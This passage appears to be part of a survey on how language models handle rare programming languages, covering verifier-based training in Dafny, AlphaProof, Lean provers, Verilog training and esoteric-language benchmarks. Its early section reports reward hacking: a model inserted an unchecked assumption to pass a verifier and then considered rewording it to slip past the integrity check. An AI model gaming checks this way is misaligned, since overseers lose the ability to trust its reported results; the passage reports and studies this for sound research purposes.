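If the programmer forgot the third "ensures" line, a program consisting only of "pos := |list|" would pass with a correct proof, although it would be useless because it reports every number as absent. It would pass because its result is no greater than the list's length, and the second line doesn't restrict a result equal to the length.

Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse, because a model that can change the specification may learn to weaken it instead of solving the task. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model writes the specifications for Dafny programs, and part of its reward depends on whether the verifier finds each specification consistent with the code. If that were the whole reward, the model would also be rewarded for a specification that requires nothing of the code.

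Ma and colleagues give the model a fixed specification and compare it with the one in the submitted program. The model can rename a variable or change the layout, but it can't add, remove or alter a requirement. A second check looks for commands that make the verifier accept a statement without proof. In one training episode, the model worked out that the specification was impossible to satisfy. It inserted an unchecked assumption, and the verifier accepted the program. The second check caught the assumption, and on the next turn the model considered whether a differently worded one would get through.

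These checks don't establish whether the original specification matches what its author meant. Mathematicians have the same problem when they translate a theorem into Lean. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports several misstated theorems in Formal Conjectures, a public collection, found when the paper's system produced suspiciously short disproofs. The collection's version of the Poincaré conjecture, for example, lacked a necessary condition. A statement that is too weak is harder to notice, because it leads to an easy proof instead of a surprising disproof.

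### A reward for partly finished proofs

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen models on existing programs in Dafny and Nagini. In one task, the model received a specification and wrote both the code and the proof annotations. In the other, it received correct code and wrote only the annotations. It had up to 20 turns to run the verifier, see which proof obligations had failed, run the program and revise it.

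A pass-or-fail reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. The researchers therefore used the verifier's error messages to calculate a more detailed score:

*s* = *Ω* + 2*V* − *A* − 3*P*

*Ω* is the weighted share of proof obligations that the program meets. *V* is 1 if the program passes the verifier and both integrity checks, *A* is 1 if the model altered the specification, and *P* is 1 if it assumed something it should have proved. Each is 0 otherwise. The researchers count the obligations before training, so the model can't raise *Ω* by adding trivial invariants.

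If the three "ensures" lines were the only obligations, the correct search program would score 3 and the one that always returns the list's length would score 0.67. A program that passed only because the model deleted the third line would score at most 0, and one that assumed the third line would score at most −2. Submitting nothing scores −1.5.

When every attempt in a group fails, this reward could still favour useless programs, as partial credit in *Agnostics* favoured Lua programs that printed "0". The risk was probably smaller here because the largest model could solve about two-thirds of the Dafny tasks before training, so many groups would have included a complete solution.

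The table shows the percentage of held-out Dafny tasks that this model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved after different kinds of training.

| Training | Annotations only | Code and annotations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuning on reference proofs | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Obligation-based reward | 76.7 | 93.5 |

Fine-tuning on human-written proofs made the model worse. However, the training set was small and contained finished programs, while the test required the model to repair its own mistakes over several turns, so more Dafny code could still help.

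When the model had to write both code and annotations, the pass-or-fail reward added only 4.9 points, compared with 27.4 for the obligation-based reward under the same settings and number of training steps. Most of the gain therefore depended on information about how an attempt had failed, which many checkers don't provide. When the model wrote only annotations, the two rewards worked about equally well.

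The researchers also used a second model, which they had already trained to write annotations, to rewrite the annotations in each submission. They counted the better version. Without this help, the first model scored 88.7% after training, so most of the improvement came from its own training.

The model's score rose from 67.9% to 92.4% on short Dafny problems adapted from HumanEval, which the researchers had not used in training. The final score is close to the best models' scores on the original Python problems, but the Dafny model had 20 turns and a formal specification. Its score on a Verus version of the problems rose from 17.2% to 36.6%, although the training included neither Rust nor Verus.

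#### How reliable are the gains?

The researchers saved the model at several points in training and reported the version that scored highest on the held-out tasks, which probably makes the final scores somewhat too high. There were only 124 Dafny tasks for code and annotations.

The Nagini results look even better but are less certain. The share of tasks for which the model wrote a verified program rose from 56.3% to 100%, and its score for annotations alone rose from 3.1% to 68.8%. Ma and colleagues list 109 held-out tasks for the first test and 58 for the second, but no whole number of successes out of 109 gives 56.3%, and none out of 58 gives 3.1% or 68.8%. All four scores would fit a sample of 32 tasks. If each test used 32 tasks, a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate of about 91%.

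Each Nagini program models the behaviour needed to fix an issue in a real Python project, so proving the program correct doesn't prove that the project is fixed. In another experiment, the agent had to supply both a verified program and a repair to the project. After training, it verified 88.1% of the programs but fixed only 72.5% of the issues, up from 59.6%. Training used project tests to reward the repairs, so that rise can't be attributed to the verifier alone.

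### How AlphaProof made its training problems

Human-written Lean was too scarce to train a strong prover. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that Google DeepMind therefore fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean statements for AlphaProof. AlphaProof then searched for proofs or disproofs, and Lean checked them. Each verified proof reinforced AlphaProof's language model, which helped it solve harder problems. Over several weeks, the system proved or disproved millions of statements.

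A mistranslated problem could still be useful for training. Lean checks the proof against the formal statement, so the reward is correct even if the statement no longer matches the original problem. If the mistake made the statement false, AlphaProof could try to disprove it. In a contest, however, a mistranslation would mean solving the wrong problem. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems by hand.

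AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, bringing their combined score to 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof also trained on variations of the problems during the contest.

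The team published its method in *Nature* in November 2025. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the researchers acknowledged limitations on difficult problems outside competition mathematics. The contest result depended on the translated problems, the checker, the search and a lot of computing, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Lean proving in 2026

General-purpose models now match or beat most specialized Lean systems. Moalla and colleagues tested several with h1, a simple harness in which a model edits a Lean file, receives the errors after every edit and can search Mathlib. If the final check rejects the proof, the model summarizes its findings and continues until it succeeds or the budget runs out.

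With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, h1 proved 670 of the 672 theorems in PutnamBench, a collection from an undergraduate mathematics contest. AlphaProof had scored 56%. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists several systems reported to have proved all 672 by the end of September 2026, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 of the 100 problems in FATE-X, which contains algebra at the level of doctoral qualifying exams or beyond. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) cites a result of 0% for earlier open-source provers. In h1, GPT-5.6 Sol also proved eight of 236 statements that Formal Conjectures had listed as open. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap general model, solved 43 FATE-X problems, compared with the published score of 34 for Leanstral 1.5, a specialized prover.

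These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest data hypothesis, since Lean is still rare compared with Python. But they don't establish the checking hypothesis, because the developers may have trained these models on synthetic Lean data or with feedback from the Lean checker. Skill at mathematics written in ordinary language could also carry over to Lean. Requena and colleagues note that, a few years ago, general models often needed special training to write Lean at all.

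The checker also helps models that receive no further training. Requena and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 PutnamBench problems many times. They compared independent attempts with attempts in which the model first saw its previous attempt and Lean's errors. This feedback improved results more than any other component they tested. A memory of earlier attempts came second, and tools for searching Mathlib and the web helped less.

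The design of the harness can have an even larger effect than in these results. Moalla and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on the same 100 problems with a limit of $20 per problem. The model solved 18 with Requena and colleagues' harness and 69 with h1, which allows many small edits instead of requiring a complete new proof each time. Without h1's tools for searching, testing fragments and inspecting definitions, the model solved 49.

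### Checking a circuit

Verilog code describes the parts of a digital circuit and how they connect. Many circuits have a reset signal that returns them to a known state and a clock signal that sets when their memory updates. A design can therefore give the right output at first and the wrong one several clock ticks later.

Engineers usually check a design by simulation. A program called a testbench feeds inputs to the simulated circuit and compares its outputs with the expected ones. Like ordinary software testing, simulation can miss errors that occur only with unusual inputs. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion, far too many to try.

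Formal equivalence checking instead proves that a circuit behaves exactly like a trusted reference design for every input. *VeriInteresting* (2026) notes that this gives a stronger guarantee but takes more computing power and requires a reference design. If the reference is wrong, a circuit with the same fault will pass the check.

### CodeV-R1 and its Verilog training

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write Verilog. They call their check of the model's designs equivalence checking, but it is a simulation with random inputs. For a circuit without memory, it compares the model's design with a reference on 100,000 inputs. For a circuit with memory, it also varies the reset signal and compares the outputs after every clock change.

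To test this method, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 add subtle errors to circuits with memory. The simulation caught 65% of them, compared with 40% for testbenches that DeepSeek-V3 wrote. Some of the missed errors may have been harmless changes, but the check is clearly weaker than a proof. The simulation wrongly rejected only 0.3% of correct designs, so a model would seldom go unrewarded for a correct design.

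The researchers started with about 150,000 Verilog snippets from GitHub. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a description of each one, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote a new design from the description. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 87,000 of R1's answers, which they chose because Qwen models had failed those tasks. They had not yet compared these answers with the original code, so many could have been wrong.

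The reinforcement learning data included only tasks where R1's design had matched the original in simulation, which made it likely that the task descriptions were accurate. Removing tasks that the fine-tuned model always solved left about 3,100, which were used for training with a variant of GRPO.

The table shows the pass@1 scores, in per cent, on four Verilog tests.

| Test | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 |
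|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTLLM v1.1 | 32.2 | 57.4 | 72.9 | 64.8 |
| RTLLM v2 | 36.1 | 57.2 | 68.0 | 64.7 |
| VerilogEval v1, human-written | 31.9 | 65.7 | 69.9 | 81.5 |
| VerilogEval v2, from specifications | 31.3 | 65.2 | 68.8 | 77.5 |

Fine-tuning on the stronger model's answers accounts for most of the gain on every test. On VerilogEval v2, it added 33.9 points, and reinforcement learning added another 3.6. On RTLLM v1.1, reinforcement learning added 15.5 points and raised the small model's score above the stronger model's, which fine-tuning alone had not done.

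Copying worked much better here than in the Fortran experiment, probably because DeepSeek-R1 was already good at Verilog, while Claude Sonnet 4 was a weak teacher of Fortran. It is much easier to improve a model's ability in a rare language when a competent teacher already exists, but that doesn't explain how the teacher learned the language.

Other researchers have used reinforcement learning for Verilog. *VeriReason* (2025) reports up to 2.8 times as many correct first attempts as its baseline models. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026) adds rewards for a circuit's power use, speed and area. A circuit can pass its testbench and still be uneconomical to manufacture, so a reward for correctness alone leaves out much of what an engineer wants.

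### Scarce code and gains from reinforcement learning

Research datasets give a rough idea of how much public code exists. DafnyBench, the source of Ma and colleagues' Dafny tasks, has 785 human-written programs, while Zhu and colleagues gathered about 150,000 Verilog snippets from GitHub. The next table lists these sources alongside the gains from reinforcement learning.

| Language | Source of training tasks | Tasks used | Before → after (%) |
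|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 785 programs | 626 | 66.1 → 93.5 |
| Verilog (RTLLM v1.1) | About 150,000 snippets | About 3,100 | 57.4 → 72.9 |
| Verus | Dafny training only | 0 | 17.2 → 36.6 |

Dafny gained more than Verilog despite having far fewer examples, so the amount of code alone doesn't explain the gains. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ in difficulty, and the Dafny model has five times as many parameters as the Verilog model and could use Dafny's verifier during the test. The table omits Lean because neither AlphaProof's contest result nor the h1 scores compare a model before and after reinforcement learning.

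The Dafny experiment best isolates the effect of training against a checker. Synthetic problems can't explain the gain because the tasks came from existing programs, and feedback during the test can't explain it because the model could use the verifier for 20 turns both before and after training. The Verilog experiment separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of copying a teacher, but both stages used descriptions that a model had written. In Lean, feedback, search and the harness can greatly change the same model's results.

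A strict checker can't make up for a model that is too weak. Ma and colleagues also trained models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to write Nagini annotations. The smallest never completed a held-out proof, and the others never exceeded 3.4%, despite partial credit for unfinished proofs. The 35-billion-parameter model started at 3.1% and reached 68.8%. The models differ in generation and design as well as size, so size may not be the only reason for the gap.

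Claude Opus 4.7 solved 97.6% of the Dafny tasks with code and annotations in the same harness, without Ma and colleagues' training. A model can therefore be good at a rare language. As with the Lean results, outsiders can't tell how much of this skill came from data, training against verifiers or transfer.

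## Esoteric languages and agents that write their own tools

Unlike Dafny and Verilog, esoteric languages have no practical use, so developers have hardly any reason to build training environments for them. They also have very little public code, so both hypotheses predict that models will fail.

### Five deliberately awkward languages

Urban Müller created Brainfuck in 1993 as a challenge to build the smallest possible compiler. A program works on a long row of memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The language has only eight commands and no variables or functions. The commands `>` and `<` move the pointer right and left, `+` and `-` add or subtract 1, `,` reads a character, and `.` prints one. `[` and `]` enclose a loop that repeats until the current cell is 0.

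The program `++>+++[<+>-]<` adds 2 and 3:

| Code | What happens | Cell 0 | Cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `++` | Adds 2 to cell 0 | 2 | 0 |
| `>+++` | Moves right and adds 3 to cell 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `[<+>-]`, first pass | Adds 1 to cell 0 and takes 1 from cell 1 | 3 | 2 |
| `[<+>-]`, second pass | The same | 4 | 1 |
| `[<+>-]`, third pass | The same, and the loop ends because cell 1 is 0 | 5 | 0 |
| `<` | Moves back to cell 0 | 5 | 0 |

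Putting `.` at the end would print the character with code 5, which is invisible. To print the digit "5", which has code 53, the program would have to add 48 first.

Reading numbers causes the same trouble. In an example from *EsoLang-Bench*, a model had to add two numbers from the input. Its first attempt, `,>,[<+>-]<.`, uses the same loop. Given "5 7", this program reads the "5" (code 53) and the space (code 32), adds the codes, and prints character 85, "U". The paper lists a different output, which is also wrong. A correct program has to skip the space, turn digits into numbers, handle minus signs, and spread any result above 255 over several cells.

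The other four languages are awkward in different ways:

- **Befunge-98** programs are grids of one-character commands. `"!dlroW olleH">:#,_@` prints "Hello World!". The text is backwards because the program puts the letters on a stack, a pile from which it takes the most recent item first. The loop then runs to the right to check whether any letters remain and to the left to print one.
- **Whitespace** programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. A number is a sign followed by binary digits, with a space for 0 and a tab for 1.
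- **Unlambda** has no variables, only functions that apply to other functions. Even a number has to be built out of functions.
- **Shakespeare** programs are plays, and the characters are the variables. "A cat" is worth 1 and each adjective doubles it, so "a big big cat" is worth 4. When one character tells another "Speak your mind", the program prints the listener's value as a character.

All five can in principle express any algorithm that Python can.

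### What EsoLang-Bench tested

*EsoLang-Bench* has 80 problems in four tiers of 20, ranging from printing "Hello World" to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. To solve a problem, a program has to print exactly the right output on all six tests. Each prompt included about 80 to 140 lines of documentation for the language, and the models had no internet access.

The researchers tried five methods. In the first, the model received only the documentation and the problem. In the second, it also saw three worked examples. In the third, it revised its program up to five times after seeing the interpreter's output. In the fourth, a second model call criticized each failed program. In the fifth, separate calls planned, wrote and criticized the program.

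The table shows how many of the 80 problems each model solved with its best method.

| Model | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Unlambda | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high reasoning effort) | 5 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, while Qwen and Kimi missed one in each language. In the esoteric languages, no model solved a problem above the easiest tier.

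Feedback from the interpreter helped most. GPT-5.4 solved two Befunge problems without it and nine with it, the benchmark's highest score at 11.2%. Adding a critic or a planner required more model calls but didn't help further.

*EsoLang-Bench* reports that the three worked examples added 0.8 percentage points on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. The scores in its table imply a smaller gain of 0.25 percentage points, from 26 to 31 solved problems out of 2,000 across all models and languages. An earlier version of the paper's abstract concluded that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model has already learned, instead of teaching it something new.

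According to the paper's appendix, the examples in this experiment were solutions to problems in the benchmark itself, such as "Hello World" and adding two integers. Copying them would have solved three problems, yet in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and language, the model solved fewer. Unless the models failed to copy the solutions, something was probably wrong with the examples, so the result is weak evidence that models can't learn from examples.

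### Programs that don't parse and programs with wrong logic

When GPT-5.4 had only the documentation, how its programs failed depended on the language. In Brainfuck and Befunge, only 15% to 20% of its attempts were invalid programs, while 35% to 60% ran but printed the wrong output. Typically the model chose a suitable algorithm but moved the pointer one cell too far or sent execution in the wrong direction. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of its attempts failed before they could run. Its Shakespeare programs, which are written as plays, often had characters speak before they were introduced, for instance.

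The researchers link this pattern to the amount of public code. They argue that a model learns the grammar of a fairly rare language but not how to use it, and doesn't learn even the grammar of an extremely rare one. To measure rarity, they counted the GitHub repositories tagged with each language in May 2026 and found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace, 86 for Befunge, 25 for Unlambda and 11 for Shakespeare.

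The repository counts don't fit the explanation well, because Befunge has fewer repositories than Whitespace. Grammar strictness explains the pattern at least as well. Brainfuck ignores every character that isn't a command, so only unmatched brackets make a program invalid. Befunge also has hardly any grammar to violate. Shakespeare and Unlambda have many more rules that a program can break before it runs.

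The models' score of zero in Whitespace doesn't show that they couldn't work out the language's commands, because it was caused partly by unwanted text. The models kept adding visible text, such as an introduction in English, even when the prompt told them not to. The interpreter rejected these programs, although the paper describes Whitespace as ignoring visible characters. The programs might have failed even in a more tolerant interpreter, since the spaces between English words would count as commands.

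### The claim about memorization

In March 2026, the *EsoLang-Bench* project page contrasted scores of about 90% in Python with 3.8% in esoteric languages, and said this showed that models rely on memorized training data instead of genuine reasoning. The abstract of the latest version, from May, drops this claim and describes the benchmark as testing how well models generalize to unfamiliar languages.

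The later wording is better supported because a low score in Brainfuck shows only that a skill didn't carry over, not how the model solves the same problem in Python. Similarly, someone who can explain a proof in English but not in Finnish hasn't necessarily memorized the English explanation.

### Are the languages just hard?

Most human programmers would also do badly if they had to write Brainfuck without running it, so the low scores may reflect the languages' design more than the models' lack of training data. *EsoLang-Bench* has no human scores for comparison. One of its researchers solved most of the problems with the same documentation, which shows that the tasks are possible, but they could test each program in the interpreter while writing it.

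In the paper, the researchers accept much of this objection. They give scarce data and deliberately exotic syntax as two reasons for the benchmark's difficulty, and call the syntax the more important one. The difficulty tiers don't reflect the syntax, because the researchers rated each problem by how hard it would be in a conventional language. Adding two integers counts as easy, though in Brainfuck it requires everything described above.

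In an appendix on tractability, the researchers defend scarce data as the main cause. They argue that difficulty alone doesn't explain the single-digit scores, because AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made new mathematical discoveries. This doesn't answer the objection that Brainfuck makes easy problems hard to write down. Models can already solve these 80 problems in Python, so their problem-solving ability isn't in dispute.

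They also say that models remain accurate in Rust and other languages with less public code. But Rust was designed for practical use, so it differs from Brainfuck in design as well as in the amount of code. *Multi-LCB* also found that some models do far worse in Rust than in Python. Finally, they contrast the sudden drop to zero beyond the easiest tier of *EsoLang-Bench* with a test of recognizing convex functions, in which scores declined gradually as the formulas became more deeply nested. This comparison is suggestive at best, because a task about formulas gives little indication of how scores should fall in Brainfuck.

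The researchers acknowledge that they can't establish the cause without a controlled experiment, such as inventing a small language and varying how much of it appears in a model's training data.

### The same problems with files and an interpreter

Two months after the benchmark first appeared, its two researchers and a new colleague were studying what happens when a model can work on these problems as programmers normally would. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested six coding agents on the same 80 problems in four of the five languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

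Each agent worked through all 80 problems in a fixed order in a single session. It could create files, keep them for later problems, and run programs on its own inputs any number of times. It could submit up to three solutions per problem and was told only how many of the six hidden tests each solution passed. The prompt contained a short guide to the language but no solved problems.

The table shows the number of problems solved out of 80.

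| Agent | Harness | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high reasoning effort) | Codex | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Codex | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenCode | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

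Variation between runs doesn't explain the large differences, since two repeat sessions for each combination never changed a score by more than two problems. The harness doesn't explain them either. When Sharma and colleagues ran Opus and GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, the models solved only one or two fewer problems in Brainfuck and Befunge.

The six agents' scores differ much more on esoteric languages than on familiar work. Their averages range from 11% to nearly 100% on esoteric languages, but all six score between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified.

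### How an agent writes Brainfuck through Python

The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck or Befunge code instead of writing it themselves. This technique is known as metaprogramming, and nothing in the prompt suggested it.

Opus wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, and the longest was 115 characters. The fourth problem was to add two integers, and its handwritten solution of 1,884 characters failed the hidden tests. Opus then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code. The generated code was 24,500 characters long and passed all six hidden tests.

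The generator works like a small compiler:

1. It gives each value a name and a cell, so that the model can refer to "carry" instead of remembering that the carry is in cell 11.
2. It keeps track of the pointer and works out how many `>` or `<` commands are needed to reach a cell.
3. It has functions for basic operations, such as clearing, copying or comparing cells. Each function produces the right Brainfuck wherever the values happen to be.
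4. It combines these functions into decimal arithmetic. A number such as 999 occupies one cell per digit plus one for its sign, so it can exceed 255, and addition carries from one digit to the next as it does on paper.
5. The model uses these functions to describe the solution, runs the generator, and tests the resulting Brainfuck in the interpreter. If a test fails, it corrects the generator and produces the whole program again.
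6. It keeps the functions in a file for later problems.

A simplified version of one of these functions shows how this saves work:

```
def add_into(source, target):
    go_to(source)
    emit("[-")
    go_to(target)
    emit("+")
    go_to(source)
    emit("]")
```

If the pointer is already at the source, `add_into(1, 0)` produces `[-<+>]`, which does the same job as the loop traced above. `add_into(7, 2)` produces `[-<<<<<+>>>>>]`. Someone writing this by hand has to count the arrows every time, and moving one value to another cell can change the counts throughout the program.

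Opus can reuse the functions it writes on later problems in the same session. In a separate recorded session with looser rules, it planned to find the lowest common multiple of two numbers by reusing code it had already written for multiplication and for finding a greatest common divisor. Once such functions existed, each new problem took fewer tokens, which helps to explain why Opus used fewer tokens than Sonnet on the first 20 Brainfuck problems while solving more of them.

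Before attempting the first Whitespace problem, Opus wrote an 84-line Python program that turned readable commands such as "push" and "add" into spaces, tabs and line breaks. Having this program write the final file instead of the model also removes the problem of unwanted visible text.

### Forbidding generators

Sharma and colleagues tested how much the generators mattered by requiring Opus and GPT-5.4 to write the target language directly. In Brainfuck, Opus fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. Both also dropped sharply in Befunge.

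Python itself wasn't essential. Opus solved 63 Brainfuck problems with generators in JavaScript and 55 with generators in Rust. GPT-5.4 solved 77 and 79.

This experiment gives better evidence about the languages' design than the appendix on tractability does. A model can't write a working Brainfuck generator without knowing what the eight commands do, so ignorance of the commands can't be the main reason GPT-5.4 lost 50 problems. It more likely lost them because long Brainfuck programs require an enormous amount of error-free bookkeeping. More Brainfuck in the training data might make a model better at this bookkeeping, but Brainfuck would still require far more of it than Python does.

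The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the ban. The researchers enforced it partly by removing the agents' general command-line access, so the agents may also have lost other useful tools, such as scripts for testing many inputs at once.

### Written advice and working code

Sharma and colleagues then gave three weaker agents help based on the strong agents' sessions. One version of the prompt contained only written advice to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as decimal digits, test unusual inputs, and repair the generator instead of its output. Another added working helper code but no solutions to the problems. The table shows how many problems the agents solved.

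| Agent | Brainfuck: no help | Brainfuck: advice | Brainfuck: advice and code | Befunge: no help | Befunge: advice | Befunge: advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice made little difference, but the code raised Sonnet's Brainfuck score to Opus's level. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini evidently could use a generator library but couldn't build a good one, even when told what it should contain. Haiku couldn't even use the library.

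The Brainfuck help included Opus's notes on common mistakes as well as code. The Befunge result is harder to interpret, because the only code the researchers list for that language is a simulator that runs Befunge programs, and the agents already had an interpreter. Perhaps GPT-5.4 mini gained by changing the simulator to show what a program was doing at each step, but the researchers don't say whether it did. Five results in the two tables, from three different agents, are exactly 64 out of 80. The agents may all have failed the same 16 problems, or the matching scores may be a coincidence.

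More test runs didn't make up for the lack of a good strategy. When the researchers varied the limit on local runs per problem from three to unlimited, Opus solved more problems with more runs in both languages, and Sonnet did so in Befunge. Haiku stayed near the bottom however many runs it had.

### Why GPT-5.4 solved 5 problems in one study and 79 in the other

GPT-5.4 solved 5 Brainfuck problems with its best method in *EsoLang-Bench*, 29 as an agent without generators, and 79 as an agent with them. The number solved rose from 9 to 80 in Befunge, from 2 to 80 in Shakespeare, and from 0 to 80 in Whitespace. The problems were the same throughout, and solving one always required passing all six tests.

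The generators account for most of the gain in Brainfuck, but the rise from 5 to 29 must have other causes. An agent could run a program any number of times, while the models in *EsoLang-Bench* had at most five rounds of revision. It could also reuse programs that had worked on earlier problems. Length may also have mattered, because a model in *EsoLang-Bench* had to fit its program into a single response of at most 32,000 tokens, which leaves little room for a solution as long as the one Opus generated.

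The documentation also differed. The guide to Shakespeare that the agents received lists "You are 72." as invalid, because numbers have to be made from nouns and adjectives, but *EsoLang-Bench* includes that line in one of its sample solutions. If the benchmark's documentation also got such details wrong, that would explain some of the models' invalid plays.

*EsoLang-Bench* gave its models one advantage that the agents never had. When revising a program, the models saw the inputs and expected outputs of the tests that would decide their score.

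Most of the models differ between the two studies, so only GPT-5.4 allows a close comparison. Kimi K2.5 also appears in both, although the agent study's settings list kimi-k2-thinking, which may be a different model. As an agent, Kimi still solved at most five problems in each language except Whitespace, so files and an interpreter are not enough unless the model can use them well.

*EsoLang-Bench* concluded that limited knowledge of the languages held the models back, not the method for revising programs. That conclusion now looks wrong for GPT-5.4, because a different way of working took it from almost complete failure to almost complete success with no additional training.

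### Learning a language or avoiding it

Whether these agents learned Brainfuck depends on what counts as learning a language. They learned, or already knew, its rules well enough to translate Python functions into it correctly, but their results without generators show that they did not become fluent. Human programmers likewise use compilers instead of writing machine code, and they are still considered to be programming the machine. But a 24,500-character program for adding two numbers would not suit a user who wanted short, readable Brainfuck.

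Shakespeare is a better example of agents learning a language from documentation. The strong agents could write Shakespeare programs directly, so generators were not their main strategy. The language has only 11 tagged repositories, but GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems with a guide of about a page in its prompt.

Even this doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 learned the language during the session. The rules of the Shakespeare language are public, and the model's training data probably included descriptions of it and some example programs. Sharma and colleagues can't inspect that data, and they don't claim that the languages were new to the models. When the session ends, an agent also loses whatever it did learn, except what it saved in files.

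Neither hypothesis easily explains these results. GPT-5.4 had seen very little code in these languages, and its developer had no obvious reason to train it against their interpreters, yet it solved 319 of 320 problems. Its skill in common languages, especially Python, seems to have made up for the scarce code and the likely lack of such training. If so, the amount of public code in a language matters less once a model can check its results as it works and is good enough at a common language to build its own tools. The weaker agents had the same opportunities and mostly failed, so a rare language is still a serious obstacle for them.

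### Unfamiliar languages that are less awkward

Models can do poorly in unfamiliar languages that are less difficult than Brainfuck. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested models on four little-known languages, including Minipy and Pyth, which are derived from Python. Even with documentation and a few examples, the models did far worse than similar models do in common languages.

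The researchers then had models write solutions, checked them by hand, and put the correct ones into later prompts as examples. On one set of problems, accuracy in Pyth rose from 16.7% to 30.8%. In Minipy, accuracy on HumanEval rose from 51% to 65%. The low starting score in Minipy suggests that unfamiliarity alone can reduce accuracy, even when a language is close to Python. The gains show that examples can teach a model something useful, contrary to the earlier conclusion from *EsoLang-Bench*. *EsoLang-Bench* attributes the difference to the fact that examples in Pyth let a model draw on its knowledge of Python, while examples in Brainfuck do not. The strongest agents in effect found a way to use that knowledge by writing generators.

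People still don't need these languages for their work. The closest practical case is Ballerina, but Samaraweera and colleagues improved their model's Ballerina through further training. A company's internal language would be a more useful test of learning from documentation, but companies seldom have reason to publish the results. Both *EsoLang-Bench* and the agent study propose a newly constructed language instead. If it had a conventional design and no public code, researchers could measure how much a model's performance drops because a language is unfamiliar rather than because it is inherently difficult.

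## What coding scores show about general competence

People cite high coding scores to support three different claims about a model: that it writes many programming languages well, that it can pick up a language it has hardly seen, and that it can do work people pay for.

A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Sharma and colleagues tested six agents on esoteric languages. Five of them score between 81.5% and 84.7% on LiveCodeBench's Python problems, but the averages of those five in the esoteric languages range from 11.3% to 99.7%. A model that writes only Python doesn't meet the breadth standard, but it could be very useful to a company whose software is all in Python.

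### The evidence each claim needs

Measuring how well a model codes across languages requires a score for each language on the same tasks. Ivanova and colleagues report such scores for contest problems in twelve languages, but they left out Swift, Haskell and R and tested no proprietary models. Claude Fable 5.2's 96.6% on SWE-bench Multilingual is weaker evidence of broad ability because it is a single score for nine languages, each with different tasks.

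A test of whether a model can learn a programming language must use one that was missing from its training data. It must also record the help the model received, such as documentation, worked examples and the number of programs it could run before submitting one. Without this information, nobody can tell learning from prior knowledge.

Measuring how useful a model is at work requires tasks from real jobs and a way to tell whether a programmer would accept the results. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that contest problems don't cover work such as debugging old code or collaborating with other developers. Reliability also matters more at work than in a contest. According to VentureBeat, Stanford's 2026 AI Index describes the gap between capability and reliability as the defining operational challenge for IT leaders this year.

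The less reliable a model is, the more time a programmer spends checking its work for each correct program. If an attempt takes time *c*, checking it takes time *v*, and a share *p* of attempts are correct, each correct program takes (*c* + *v*) / *p* on average. Suppose checking takes 15 minutes and the attempt takes almost no time. By this rough calculation, each correct Rust program requires about 21 minutes of checking with GPT-OSS-120B, which scores 70.5%, and about 31 minutes with Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which scores 47.7%.

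### One set of scores, several winners

Which of these two models is better at programming depends on how much weight each language gets. One company might write equal amounts of Python, C++ and Java, while another writes equal amounts of Rust, Go and TypeScript. The table shows each model's average score, in per cent, for each company's mix of languages.

| Languages, equally weighted | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | GPT-OSS-120B (medium) |
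|---|---|---|
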